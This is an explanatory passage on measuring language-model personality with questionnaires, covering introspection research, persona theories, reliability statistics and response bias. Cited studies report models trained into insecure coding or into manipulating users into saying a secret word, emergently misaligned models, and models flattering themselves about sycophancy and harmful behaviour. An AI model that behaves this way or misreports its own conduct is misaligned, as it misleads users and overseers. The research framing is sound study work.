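People seem to have a way of knowing some facts about themselves that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know you are hungry without having to watch yourself eat. Philosophers call this privileged access.

A model can describe itself correctly without any such access. A chatbot may correctly name the company that made it because the name was in its training examples or its prompt. It may also correctly call itself polite because it learned from its training text that AI assistants usually are. The second kind of answer is a problem for interpreting personality scores, since every assistant would give it and it would be right only for typical ones.

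In a case described in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that seemed to introspect was apparently judging the text it had written, as any reader could. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that the model could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence guessed just as well.

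Privileged access may be too strict a requirement for personality. People often make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977, and some philosophers think we learn about our own minds largely by the same kind of inference we use on other people. A person deciding whether they are patient probably remembers times they had to wait, such as in a queue at the post office, rather than looking inward for a quantity of patience. A model in a fresh conversation has no record of earlier ones, so it has to get this information from its parameters. The experiments below test whether it does.

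### Models that predict their own answers

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict things about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be if they were asked to continue a list of animals, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran each prompt separately to see what the model did.

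Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model, training it further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same examples. If everything useful were in the examples, the two should have predicted the first model equally well on new tasks. Instead, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples did not close the gap.

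In a second experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without training it on any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

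This is evidence of privileged access, but only over a very small range of behavior. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then report a property of it, which would work when the answer is a word or a number. Their models could not predict the tone of their own film reviews or the length of their own responses. To rate "is helpful and unselfish with others" by simulation, a model would have to run through a range of conversations before producing a single digit.

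In the test closest to agreeableness, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would switch their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own switching with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's switching with 76.5% accuracy. Models can evidently learn to predict when a model will switch its answer, but a model has no advantage in predicting its own switching.

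Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different doubt about the main result. A model might beat an outsider simply because the outsider is a different sort of model. They therefore compared models with near-twins, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They measured each model's grammatical preferences directly, from the probabilities that it assigned to pairs of sentences differing in one word, and then asked it which sentence was better English. If model A can introspect, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than those of its near-twin B:

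r(answers of A, probabilities of A) > r(answers of A, probabilities of B)

Song and colleagues found no such advantage in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged grammar well when asked, so they had understood the question. But their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, and similarity between models explained what agreement there was.

Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to introspect, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Personality questionnaires are more like the study by Song and colleagues, because researchers normally give them to models that have not been trained to predict themselves. Even with such training, a model does not always predict itself better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt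 would affect an answer. Each model learned to predict the other's answers as well as the other model did.

### Models that describe a habit they were trained into

Betley and colleagues (2025) tried another approach, closer to personality because it concerns habits. They trained models to behave in a certain way, without ever describing the behaviour, and then asked the models about it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these set-ups with open models. In one, they fine-tuned a model to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller certain rewards. When they asked whether it preferred risk or safety, all of its responses counted as self-aware. In another, they trained a model to write insecure code, and it described its code correctly in about 85% of responses. In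 the third, they trained models to steer a user into saying a secret word, and 56% to 72% of the responses about the word were correct, depending on the word and the training method.

No one had told these models that they were risk-seeking or careless, so they were not repeating a description from the training examples. But the experiment by Bozoukov and colleagues suggests a fairly simple explanation for their answers. Adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) had nearly the same effect as the fine-tuning. A vector that pushes a model towards risk could make it both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. The self-description would then be a second effect of the same change, not the result of the model examining its choices.

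If one internal change caused both a model's conduct and its questionnaire answer, the answer would be a usable sign of the conduct, and would even satisfy the causal definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed. But each habit seems to have its own link between conduct and answer. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using the vector from one task on the other produced self-aware responses only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for each context. So finding that a model can describe its attitude to lotteries gives little reason to trust what it says about its patience.

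Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied a much broader disposition. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage they scored how harmful the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts were. They also had the models rate themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest.

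The self-ratings followed the changes, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between measured and self-rated harmfulness across 15 models. This experiment comes closer than the others here to testing a trait as broad as agreeableness. It shows that a model's general description of itself can shift with its behavior even when nobody trains the model on that description.

There are two reasons not to extend the result to an ordinary questionnaire score. First, the models differed enormously because the researchers had deliberately made some of them bad. An instrument that can tell a bad model from a normal one may be useless for telling two normal assistants apart. Second, the corrective training seems to have improved the models' self-ratings more than their behaviour, as one would expect if the two were learned side by side. After that training, the average harmfulness of the trivia models fell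 from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since the researchers scored harmfulness on the worst of ten responses to each prompt.

### Models that detect an injected concept

Experiments on behaviour cannot show whether a model's report depends on its internal state, because the experimenter doesn't control that state. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, controlled it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and took the difference as the model's representation of the concept. He then added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought.

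Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It had to notice the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything but still mentioned the ocean.

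Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this design tests for privileged access but question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are always true together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its activations. They could not test the Claude models this way, but two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern and also often reported an injection in the new trials. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, they failed to distinguish the first two. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise argues that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify its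 content.

Singh and colleagues also require an introspecting model to form a representation of its own representations, not just react to them. This requirement matters for theories of the mind but not much for a questionnaire, where a correct and specific answer would be useful however the model arrived at it.

The more serious obstacle for personality is that an injected concept is a passing state, not a trait. Even a model that detected every injected word could report only on its activations at that moment. When it reads the item "is helpful and unselfish with others", its activations may not contain information about whether it will give way to rude users next week.

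### Whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because it covers behaviour that people care about and uses models without special training. Blandfort and Pawar split each of nine behavioural evaluations, including sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, into conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or university subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They tested 12 model set-ups from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

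The comparisons are the important part of the design. The researchers also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' self-descriptions predicted that model.

| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
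| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same question, with the items, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The last two rows may lead partly because averaging removes noise. Averaging does not affect the comparison between a model's prediction about itself and its prediction about AI agents in general, and there, asking about "you" made the predictions no more accurate. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

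One could object that there may be nothing distinctive to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to the model. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the data allows, the specific share is

1 − (r/c)²

It was only about 0.04 for a capability evaluation, where the models found the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for evaluations of whether models break policies while acting as agents. Self-prediction was also weak in the policy evaluations, although the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

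The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When predicting harmful behaviour, the models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On sycophancy, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject.

The study does not quite settle the question for personality scores. Its correlations measure whether a model can predict where it will misbehave, while a questionnaire asks how much it misbehaves overall. Suppose a model gives way on 30% of chemistry questions and 10% of history questions. If it predicted 20% for both, it would be right on average, but it would score zero because its predictions do not distinguish the subjects. The flattering bias suggests that models are not right on average either, but a more direct test would be to have many models estimate their overall rates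 and check whether those that give way more often give higher estimates.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that some models' self-assessments of sycophancy were systematically inverted, so that the models predicted they would give way most where they did so least. These answers are wrong as reports, but someone who had checked that the inversion was stable might find them quite useful as signs of how the models behave.

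Other work is similarly cautious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate behaviour alone often cannot establish introspection, so researchers need evidence about the internal process. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that one model gave three incompatible accounts of itself depending on how the question was framed.

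### What a missing self-theory rules out

The evidence is strong enough to reject the common inference that a model is agreeable because it rated itself agreeable and is in a position to know. No experiment has shown that an assistant without special training can report its own broad dispositions better than an outsider could guess them. Models can predict some of their short answers and can sometimes describe a habit that researchers have just trained into them, but neither ability is much reason to believe a model when it says it "is helpful and unselfish with others."

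This affects the four readings of a 4.0 differently. It weakens the first, that the model has the human trait, because human scores get part of their meaning from people's knowledge of how they have behaved. The second, that the model has a stable disposition, is still possible, but the evidence has to come from observed behavior. The third is barely affected, because a character's answer to a questionnaire is part of what the character says, and an actor can answer as Scrooge without knowing how generous he himself is. The fourth is unaffected because it doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

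A researcher who already has a score can use a check from Blandfort and Pawar by giving the model the same ten items about a capable AI assistant in general. If the answers average 3.8, most of the original 4.0 could describe assistants as a group. The remaining 0.2 might be specific to this model, or it might be flattering self-description. To tell which, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with many models and see whether those with a larger difference really are more accommodating.

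## Decide who or what is answering

A person's questionnaire score clearly describes that person, but it is less clear what a language model's score describes. The ten answers that average 4.0 came from trained parameters that post-training had turned into an assistant, which was working from one prompt in one conversation. The score could describe the parameters, the assistant, or the assistant's behavior in that conversation, and these don't all last equally long.

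Of the things that could be answering, the model's parameters, also called weights, last longest. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from their training text, which carries traces of its many authors' personalities and values. But weights produce answers only in response to a prompt, and different prompts can make the same weights answer as a saint or a bully. A trait of the weights would therefore have to hold across prompts, such as the average score over a wide range of them, or how far an instruction to be rude changes the answers.

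The assistant is the character that a model produces by default after post-training. People who ask whether ChatGPT is agreeable usually mean this character. It is distinct from the model's weights, which can also produce a villain's lines in a novel without making the assistant a villain.

A prompt can modify the assistant or replace it with another persona. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the personality, role and expressive style specified in the prompt, in 54 combinations, and had two other models rate the Big Five traits in 20 dialogues per combination. A score from this kind of design describes a combination of model, personality, role and style.

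A single conversation can also count as a respondent, because each answer becomes part of the text that the next one depends on. If sampling happens to produce a "2" for "Sympathize with others' feelings", the answers that follow may be colder than they would have been after a "5".

Which respondent matters depends on how the scores will be used. A company that runs a chatbot with one fixed prompt needs to know how the model behaves under that prompt, and can ignore how the same weights behave under other prompts. Someone comparing two developers' products needs to find differences that persist across prompts.

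### The view that a model plays characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. A base model has learned to continue text by all kinds of people, so it can write in the manner of any of them, and the prompt narrows down which manner fits. Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model may not have chosen one. When the player asks what the object is, the model produces one that fits its earlier answers, and rerunning that step can produce a different object that fits equally well.

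A questionnaire could work the same way. After nine answers, the tenth only has to fit some character who might have given the first nine. The ten answers would then form a coherent profile even though no particular character was in place before the first item.

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a version of this view called the persona selection model. According to this model, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A score of 4.0 could then be read as a description of the assistant, much like a reader's description of a character in a novel, although the assistant also gives advice and writes code.

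The character view predicts that training a model in one habit should also produce other habits that the same sort of character would have. This would not follow if a model were just a collection of separate habits. The emergent misalignment that Vaugrante and colleagues studied fits this prediction. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, cite research that found "misaligned persona features" inside models. These features predict whether a model will become misaligned in this way.

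This view is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which prompts will keep the model in the assistant character. Otherwise, when a model is kind in one conversation and harsh in the next, they can always say that it switched characters, and no result could count against the theory. The view also leaves open how stable the assistant character is. Tosato and colleagues suspect that a model that simulates many personalities at once may have no stable core, but post-training might also make one character so dominant that the others rarely appear. Deciding between these possibilities requires repeated measurement.

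### What a reliability coefficient compares

The usual statistic for the reliability of a questionnaire, Cronbach's alpha, measures whether respondents who score high on one item of a scale also tend to score high on the others. The formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₓ²)

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i across respondents, and σₓ² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items rise and fall together, the totals vary much more than the separate items would suggest, and α approaches 1. If the items vary independently, the variance of the totals is just the sum of the item variances, and α is 0.

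Take two agreeableness items, the second of them already recoded, and these eight invented pairs of answers:

| Group | Answers to the two items |
|---|---|
| High | (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4), (5, 5) |
| Low | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) |

Within the high group, each item has a variance of 0.25 and the totals have a variance of 0.5, so α = 2 × (1 − 0.5/0.5) = 0. The low group gives the same result. Pooling all eight pairs gives each item a variance of 2.5 and the totals a variance of 9.5, so α = 2 × (1 − 5/9.5) = 0.95.

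The α of 0.95 means different things depending on where the answers came from. Suppose one model gave the high answers in four runs when prompted with the biography of a devoted nurse, and the low answers in four runs when prompted with the biography of a man who despises his neighbours. Then the items reliably separate the two biographies. A researcher who used only the nurse's biography would have found an α of 0, because the answers would have varied only through random sampling.

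Suppose a second model gives the same eight pairs. The α for all 16 pairs is still 0.95, even though the two models have identical average scores. If instead one model had given all the high answers and another all the low ones, under a single prompt, an α of 0.95 would mean that the items reliably separate the models. Peereboom and colleagues treat a single model as a population, with its responses as the members, so they can calculate α, but the result doesn't measure differences between models.

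If a model answers (5, 5) every time, all the variances are zero and α is undefined. If it departs from (5, 5) only occasionally and at random, α will be close to 0. A model that nearly always gives the same answers can therefore have an α that would be alarming for a human questionnaire.

### The strongest positive case

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to show that models' scores can meet the standards for human tests. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García describes the method as a framework for validating an AI evaluation and testing how well it predicts real-world behaviour.

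According to the preprint, the researchers gave each of the 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, along with 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression and creativity. They presented each of the 419 items under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 biographies, five introductory phrases and five ways of presenting the answer scale. This produced 523,750 responses per model.

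"Personality Traits in Large Language Models" counted a scale as reliable only if α and two other indices all reached 0.70. This was a sensible precaution, because the indices can disagree. On conscientiousness, the base model PaLM 62B scored 1.00 on one of the other indices, McDonald's omega, but its α was −0.55, which means that its answers to different items tended to vary in opposite directions.

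They then checked whether scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores for other traits (discriminant validity). They wanted the same-trait correlations to exceed the other-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average.

| Model | α across the five traits (IPIP-NEO) | Average same-trait correlation | Average gap to other-trait correlations |
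|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The Flan-PaLM models are versions of PaLM that Google fine-tuned to follow instructions. Base models of all sizes failed almost every test. Among the fine-tuned models, larger ones generally did better. For example, scores on the two questionnaires did not correlate in the three Llama 2 base models, but in the chat versions the correlation was about 0.6 for the smallest model and about 0.8 for the other two.

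The figures are less impressive for two reasons. First, a long scale has a high α even if its items are only loosely related. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so an α of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.35. Second, the traits overlap. Subtracting the gap from the same-trait correlation gives an average correlation between scores for different traits of about 0.42 for GPT-4o and about 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

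To test criterion validity, Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether the models' scores showed correlations that psychologists have found in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. In the larger fine-tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models, openness correlated with describing oneself as creative. Agreeableness correlated negatively with aggression in every PaLM model of 62 billion parameters or more, including the base model.

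These criteria were also questionnaires, answered by the same model under the same prompts, and the researchers recognised that this shared method could inflate the correlations. They therefore added a test outside the questionnaires that relied on steering the traits. They set a trait to one of nine levels by describing the character with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models they steered, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Moving from the lowest to the highest level shifted Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4.

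Steering all five traits at once was harder than steering one. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the researchers steered agreeableness alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when they steered all five traits together.

Finally, they had the largest model in each family write social media updates under 2,250 of the steering prompts, and a separate program estimated the writer's personality from the text. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

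### How much of the variation the prompts supplied

Serapio-García and colleagues used the model's most probable answer, so the same prompt would always give the same answer. Every difference among a model's 1,250 sets of responses therefore came from the prompt's biography, introductory phrase or answer format. Breaking the differences down by these three sources would help separate those between characters, which come from the biographies, from the unwanted ones caused by the answer format.

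Most of the biographies list hobbies, jobs and relatives, but some also describe personality. One includes "I'm usually very shy", another mentions how organised the writer is, and a third describes a fondness for blaming others. If a model is given the shy biography and then rejects both "I am the life of the party" and "is talkative", its answers will raise the α of each extraversion scale and the correlation between the scales. A careful person filling in both questionnaires on the shy writer's behalf would have the same effect, but the answers would not measure that person's own personality.

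Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that whatever makes models good at understanding language and following instructions also lets them emulate traits consistently. That would explain why the base models failed, since they have had no training in following instructions. The researchers also note that the 1,250 prompts repeat the same 50 personas in different wordings, which is one reason they put little weight on their own exploratory factor analysis.

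The comparison with people in the social media test is uneven for a similar reason. The steering prompt caused both the questionnaire answers and the updates, so the two had to agree if the model followed the prompt in both tasks. The prompts also ranged from extremely low to extremely high, and few people are as extreme as the characters they described. Correlations tend to be larger when the range is wider.

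The study does make a good case that a large instruction-tuned model can keep a described character consistent across two questionnaires and a piece of writing. This supports the third reading of a score, that it describes the character the model is presenting. The result would matter to someone who wants to replace survey respondents with a model, or who needs to check that a persona prompt worked.

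The study's closest equivalent to a score for the model itself is its median score across all the prompts. Median agreeableness on the Big Five Inventory rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 as Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters, but agreeableness on the IPIP-NEO did not noticeably rise. Results from the two questionnaires therefore matched well for differences between characters but poorly for differences between models.

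One of the Flan-PaLM variants answered two items in the study the same way under all 1,250 prompts. The researchers had to leave both items out of the reliability figures, because an item with no variance contributes nothing to a reliability coefficient. Yet these constant answers are better candidates for a disposition of the model than answers that changed with the biography in the prompt.

### What happens when the models are the respondents

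In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues compared 244 language models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories suited language models. The original items did not, but versions adapted for models were good enough, so the researchers gave the best of these to all 244 models.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. The five factors did not reappear, because four of the five dimensions merged, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Any two of those four share at least about 85% of their variance, so a model's score on one adds little information beyond its score on another. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions.

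This is consistent with the high reliabilities that Serapio-García and colleagues found. The situation matches that of the two invented models with the same eight pairs of answers, where the items separate biographies very well but don't separate the models at all. An α of 0.97 from the persona study is therefore not evidence that a questionnaire can rank models by agreeableness.

At least one other study does find differences between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, with a prompt telling them to answer as themselves. Several models' profiles kept broadly the same shape in both languages, although two versions of Claude differed little from each other.

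This finding need not contradict the 3%. With enough repeated runs, a difference of a tenth of a point between two models will be statistically significant, even if it is tiny compared with the other variation in the data. The instruments and prompts also differed. Even a reliable difference may not be a difference in personality, since response bias accounted for most of the variation between models in a battery given to 56 models.

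### Why similar scores do not rule out a shared disposition

Healthy people all have a body temperature of about 37 degrees because they share a mechanism that regulates it. One person's temperature can change as much in a day as it differs from another person's, so differences between people would account for only a modest share of the variance in a study. That result wouldn't show that people have no body temperature or that thermometers don't work on them.

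If developers trained most language models to be agreeable, comparing the models only with each other would not reveal that shared trait.

The percentage of variance that comes from differences between models also depends on what else is counted in the total. If every model scores about 4.3 on four of the traits and 2.0 on neuroticism, the difference between traits alone produces a variance of about 0.85. If models also differ from one another on each trait with a standard deviation of 0.16, their variance is 0.16² ≈ 0.026, which is 3% of the total. When the difference between traits is left out and the only other variation is noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same differences between models make up 39%.

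To detect a disposition that models share, a researcher needs to compare them with something that lacks it. The models' base versions could serve as that comparison. Zierahn and colleagues found a shift between base and tuned versions, which suggests that post-training moves many models in the same direction. A researcher cannot tell from the scores whether post-training also changed the models' conduct or only how they fill in questionnaires.

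Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores do not measure a construct equivalent to human personality in language models. Their results support this well, because the Big Five describes how individual humans differ, and the models differed little from one another and on fewer dimensions. The results suggest that a questionnaire is a poor way to choose the most agreeable of several chatbots, but they leave open whether chatbots in general are accommodating.

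### Stability across runs, order and wording

A disposition should stay the same when unrelated things change, such as the order of the questions. Tosato and colleagues tested this with their PERSIST framework. They gave more than two dozen models the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about manipulativeness, grandiosity and callousness. They put the questions in 250 random orders, reworded each question 100 times, and collected over two million responses. In most of the experiments they set the temperature to 0, so random sampling could not explain the variation in those answers.

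Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues present this as substantial instability. If a model answers only "4" or "5" to an item, a standard deviation of 0.3 means that it gives its usual answer nine times in ten. Whether this is a lot of variation depends on the comparison, since people also change some of their answers when they take a questionnaire twice.

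How much a trait score changes depends on whether the changes in its items cancel out. If ten items each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.3/√10 ≈ 0.09, so a score of 4.0 would normally stay between about 3.8 and 4.2. If all ten move together, the standard deviation of the mean is still 0.3, and the score could easily be 3.5 in one order and 4.5 in another.

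There is reason to expect the answers to shift together to some extent, because question order affects them through the preceding conversation. Shuffling the questions changed the answers only when the model could see its earlier ones. At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer every time to an item presented alone, so the variation came from the conversation before it. Keeping that conversation in view made the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent, but made the four larger ones more consistent. The larger models may have been better at matching their earlier answers, as the character view would predict of a good role-player.

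Rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering alone in the four larger models, but the difference was not significant in the smaller ones. A large model that looks steady when a researcher reorders the questions may therefore look less steady when the researcher rewords them.

Tosato and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before it answered usually made its answers less consistent across runs, although they had expected the opposite. The model wrote a different justification in each run, and the justifications led to different answers. Yet most of the models assigned a higher probability to their final answer when they reasoned first. Once a model has written out a case for "4", it is very likely to answer "4", so the probability of the final answer is a poor guide to what the model would answer in another run.

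The answers varied about as much after the researchers rewrote the items to test whether the references to human life in many of them caused the variation. For instance, "Tends to find fault with others" became "Leans towards a critical tone". Persona prompts had mixed effects. The answers were steadier with a Buddhist monk persona than with the default assistant, and less steady with a persona with schizophrenia.

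Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the greater consistency of large models may be partly an artefact. Larger models gave more extreme scores, and a score close to 5 has little room to vary upwards. They also suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. This goes well beyond their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers that became more consistent as model size increased.

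Other work falls between these results. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues found moderate reliability when they varied the items and prompts of tests for sexism, racism and morality in 17 models. *Personality testing of large language models* reports limited stability over time and a prosocial profile.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring traits from a model's internal activations. In three small models, this method's scores varied less across ten sets of prompts than scores from two questionnaires. But stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a method, because one that gave every model a score of 3.0 would be even more stable.

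Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise that any one prompt adds to a score. Suppose that models differ in agreeableness with a standard deviation of 0.16, as in the invented example, and that the order and wording of the questions add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A score from one administration then has a reliability of 0.16²/(0.16² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.22 for telling models apart. The average of 20 administrations, each with a different order and wording, has a reliability of about 0.85. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that is the same in every administration, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever an item states.

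## Separate the content of the answers from response bias

The 1.2-point gap between the two halves of the invented model's answers could be a sign of response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, or yea-saying. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for its effect on surveys.

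*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses a simple model of answering to separate response bias from the trait. The calculation needs only the mean answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so anyone who has a language model's individual answers can repeat it.

### Splitting a score into trait and bias

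Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is their response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore shifts answers to the two kinds of items in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction. Someone with a trait level of 4 and no bias would answer 4 on average to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. A bias of 0.5 would raise these averages to 4.5 and 2.5.

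Averaging over enough items makes the noise small. If F is the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R is the raw mean for the reverse-keyed items, before recoding, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

In the invented example, F is 4.6 and R is 2.6. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.6 − 2.6)/2 = 4.0, and the bias estimate is (4.6 + 2.6)/2 − 3 = 0.6. The trait estimate equals the ordinary score because the questionnaire has five items of each kind, so the bias raises one half of the recoded answers as much as it lowers the other. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* points out that this cancellation protects people's scores on that inventory, which also has equal numbers of the two kinds of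 item.

With an uneven mix of items, the bias no longer cancels. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. A model with the same answering habits would get quite different scores from different selections of items:

| Items in the questionnaire | Agreeableness score |
|---|---|
| 10 forward-keyed | 4.6 |
| 8 forward-keyed, 2 reverse-keyed | 4.36 |
| 5 forward-keyed, 5 reverse-keyed | 4.0 |
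| 2 forward-keyed, 8 reverse-keyed | 3.64 |
| 10 reverse-keyed | 3.4 |

A developer who wanted a model to look agreeable could simply leave out the reverse-keyed items.

### What the correlation between the two halves shows

A single model's answers give one value of F and one of R. With many respondents, a researcher can also check how F and R correlate. If respondents differ mainly in agreeableness, those who agree most with "Sympathize with others' feelings" will disagree most with "Insult people", so the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, some will give high answers to everything and others low answers, so the correlation will be positive.

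In symbols, write σθ² for the variance of the trait across respondents and σb² for the variance of the bias. Since θ enters F and R with opposite signs and b enters both with the same sign, their covariance is

Cov(F, R) = σb² − σθ²

If trait and bias are independent of each other, F and R each have a variance of σb² + σθ², apart from a little leftover noise. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

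ρ = (σb² − σθ²)/(σb² + σθ²)

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

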